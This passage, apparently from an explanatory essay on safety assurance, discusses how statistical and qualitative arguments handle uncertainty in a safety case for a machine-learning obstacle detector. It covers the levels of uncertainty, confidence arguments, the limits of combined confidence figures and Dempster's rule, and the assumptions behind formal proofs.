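| 2 | The probability itself | The test shows only that the miss rate is below 0.002 |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | The test contains few winter scenes, and some labels are wrong |
| 4 | How the situation works at all | Nobody has considered fallen power lines |

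Statistics can describe the first two levels, the first with a calibrated confidence and the second with a bound computed from test data. At the third level, a number is no more reliable than the judgment that the evidence is relevant. At the fourth, Burton and Herd consider reliable numerical statements impossible. A developer who presents only a calibration result therefore omits the uncertainties that are hardest to reduce with more data of the same kind.

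They describe a way to separate the two kinds of argument. The main argument links claims to evidence. A second argument gives reasons for confidence in the main one and attaches to it at three kinds of points. For the obstacle detector, the second argument might support the description of the operating domain, the quality of the test data, and the inference from missed images to missed obstacles.

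One possible objection is that qualitative arguments let developers explain away bad results. Burton and Herd admit that when a safety case mixes numbers and judgment, it is not always clear what level of residual risk the developer has argued for. The danger is smaller if developers may use qualitative arguments to narrow a claim but never to improve a measured result. For example, a developer with little winter data could restrict the claim to summer, but couldn't cite its engineers' experience to lower the measured miss rate.

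Some researchers assign a number to the confidence in each part of a safety case and combine the numbers. Burton and Herd point out that such methods need reliable inputs, which are themselves a matter of judgment. Cheng and colleagues, who include Burton, found a more basic problem: the combined confidence can be high even when the argument lacks a claim it needs. Their proof that enlarged boxes would cover pedestrians failed until they added the claim that the labels cover pedestrians. Yet a developer who was certain of the original claims might have used Dempster's rule, a standard rule for combining evidence, to conclude that the boxes were certain to cover pedestrians.

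A combined confidence figure is only an upper limit, because it covers only the claims that have been written down. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five stated premises behind the obstacle detector's hazard rate. Even if doubts about the premises never overlap, the assessor can be at least 75% sure that all five hold. But if the argument also depends on an unstated claim that the labels are correct, and the assessor is only 60% sure of that, confidence in all the required claims together can't exceed 60%.

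A formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from the claims, but someone still has to test whether the claims are true. To complete their proof, Cheng and colleagues assumed that whatever holds for the detector throughout the training data also holds throughout operation. They call this an extremely strong condition, and no real dataset could guarantee it.
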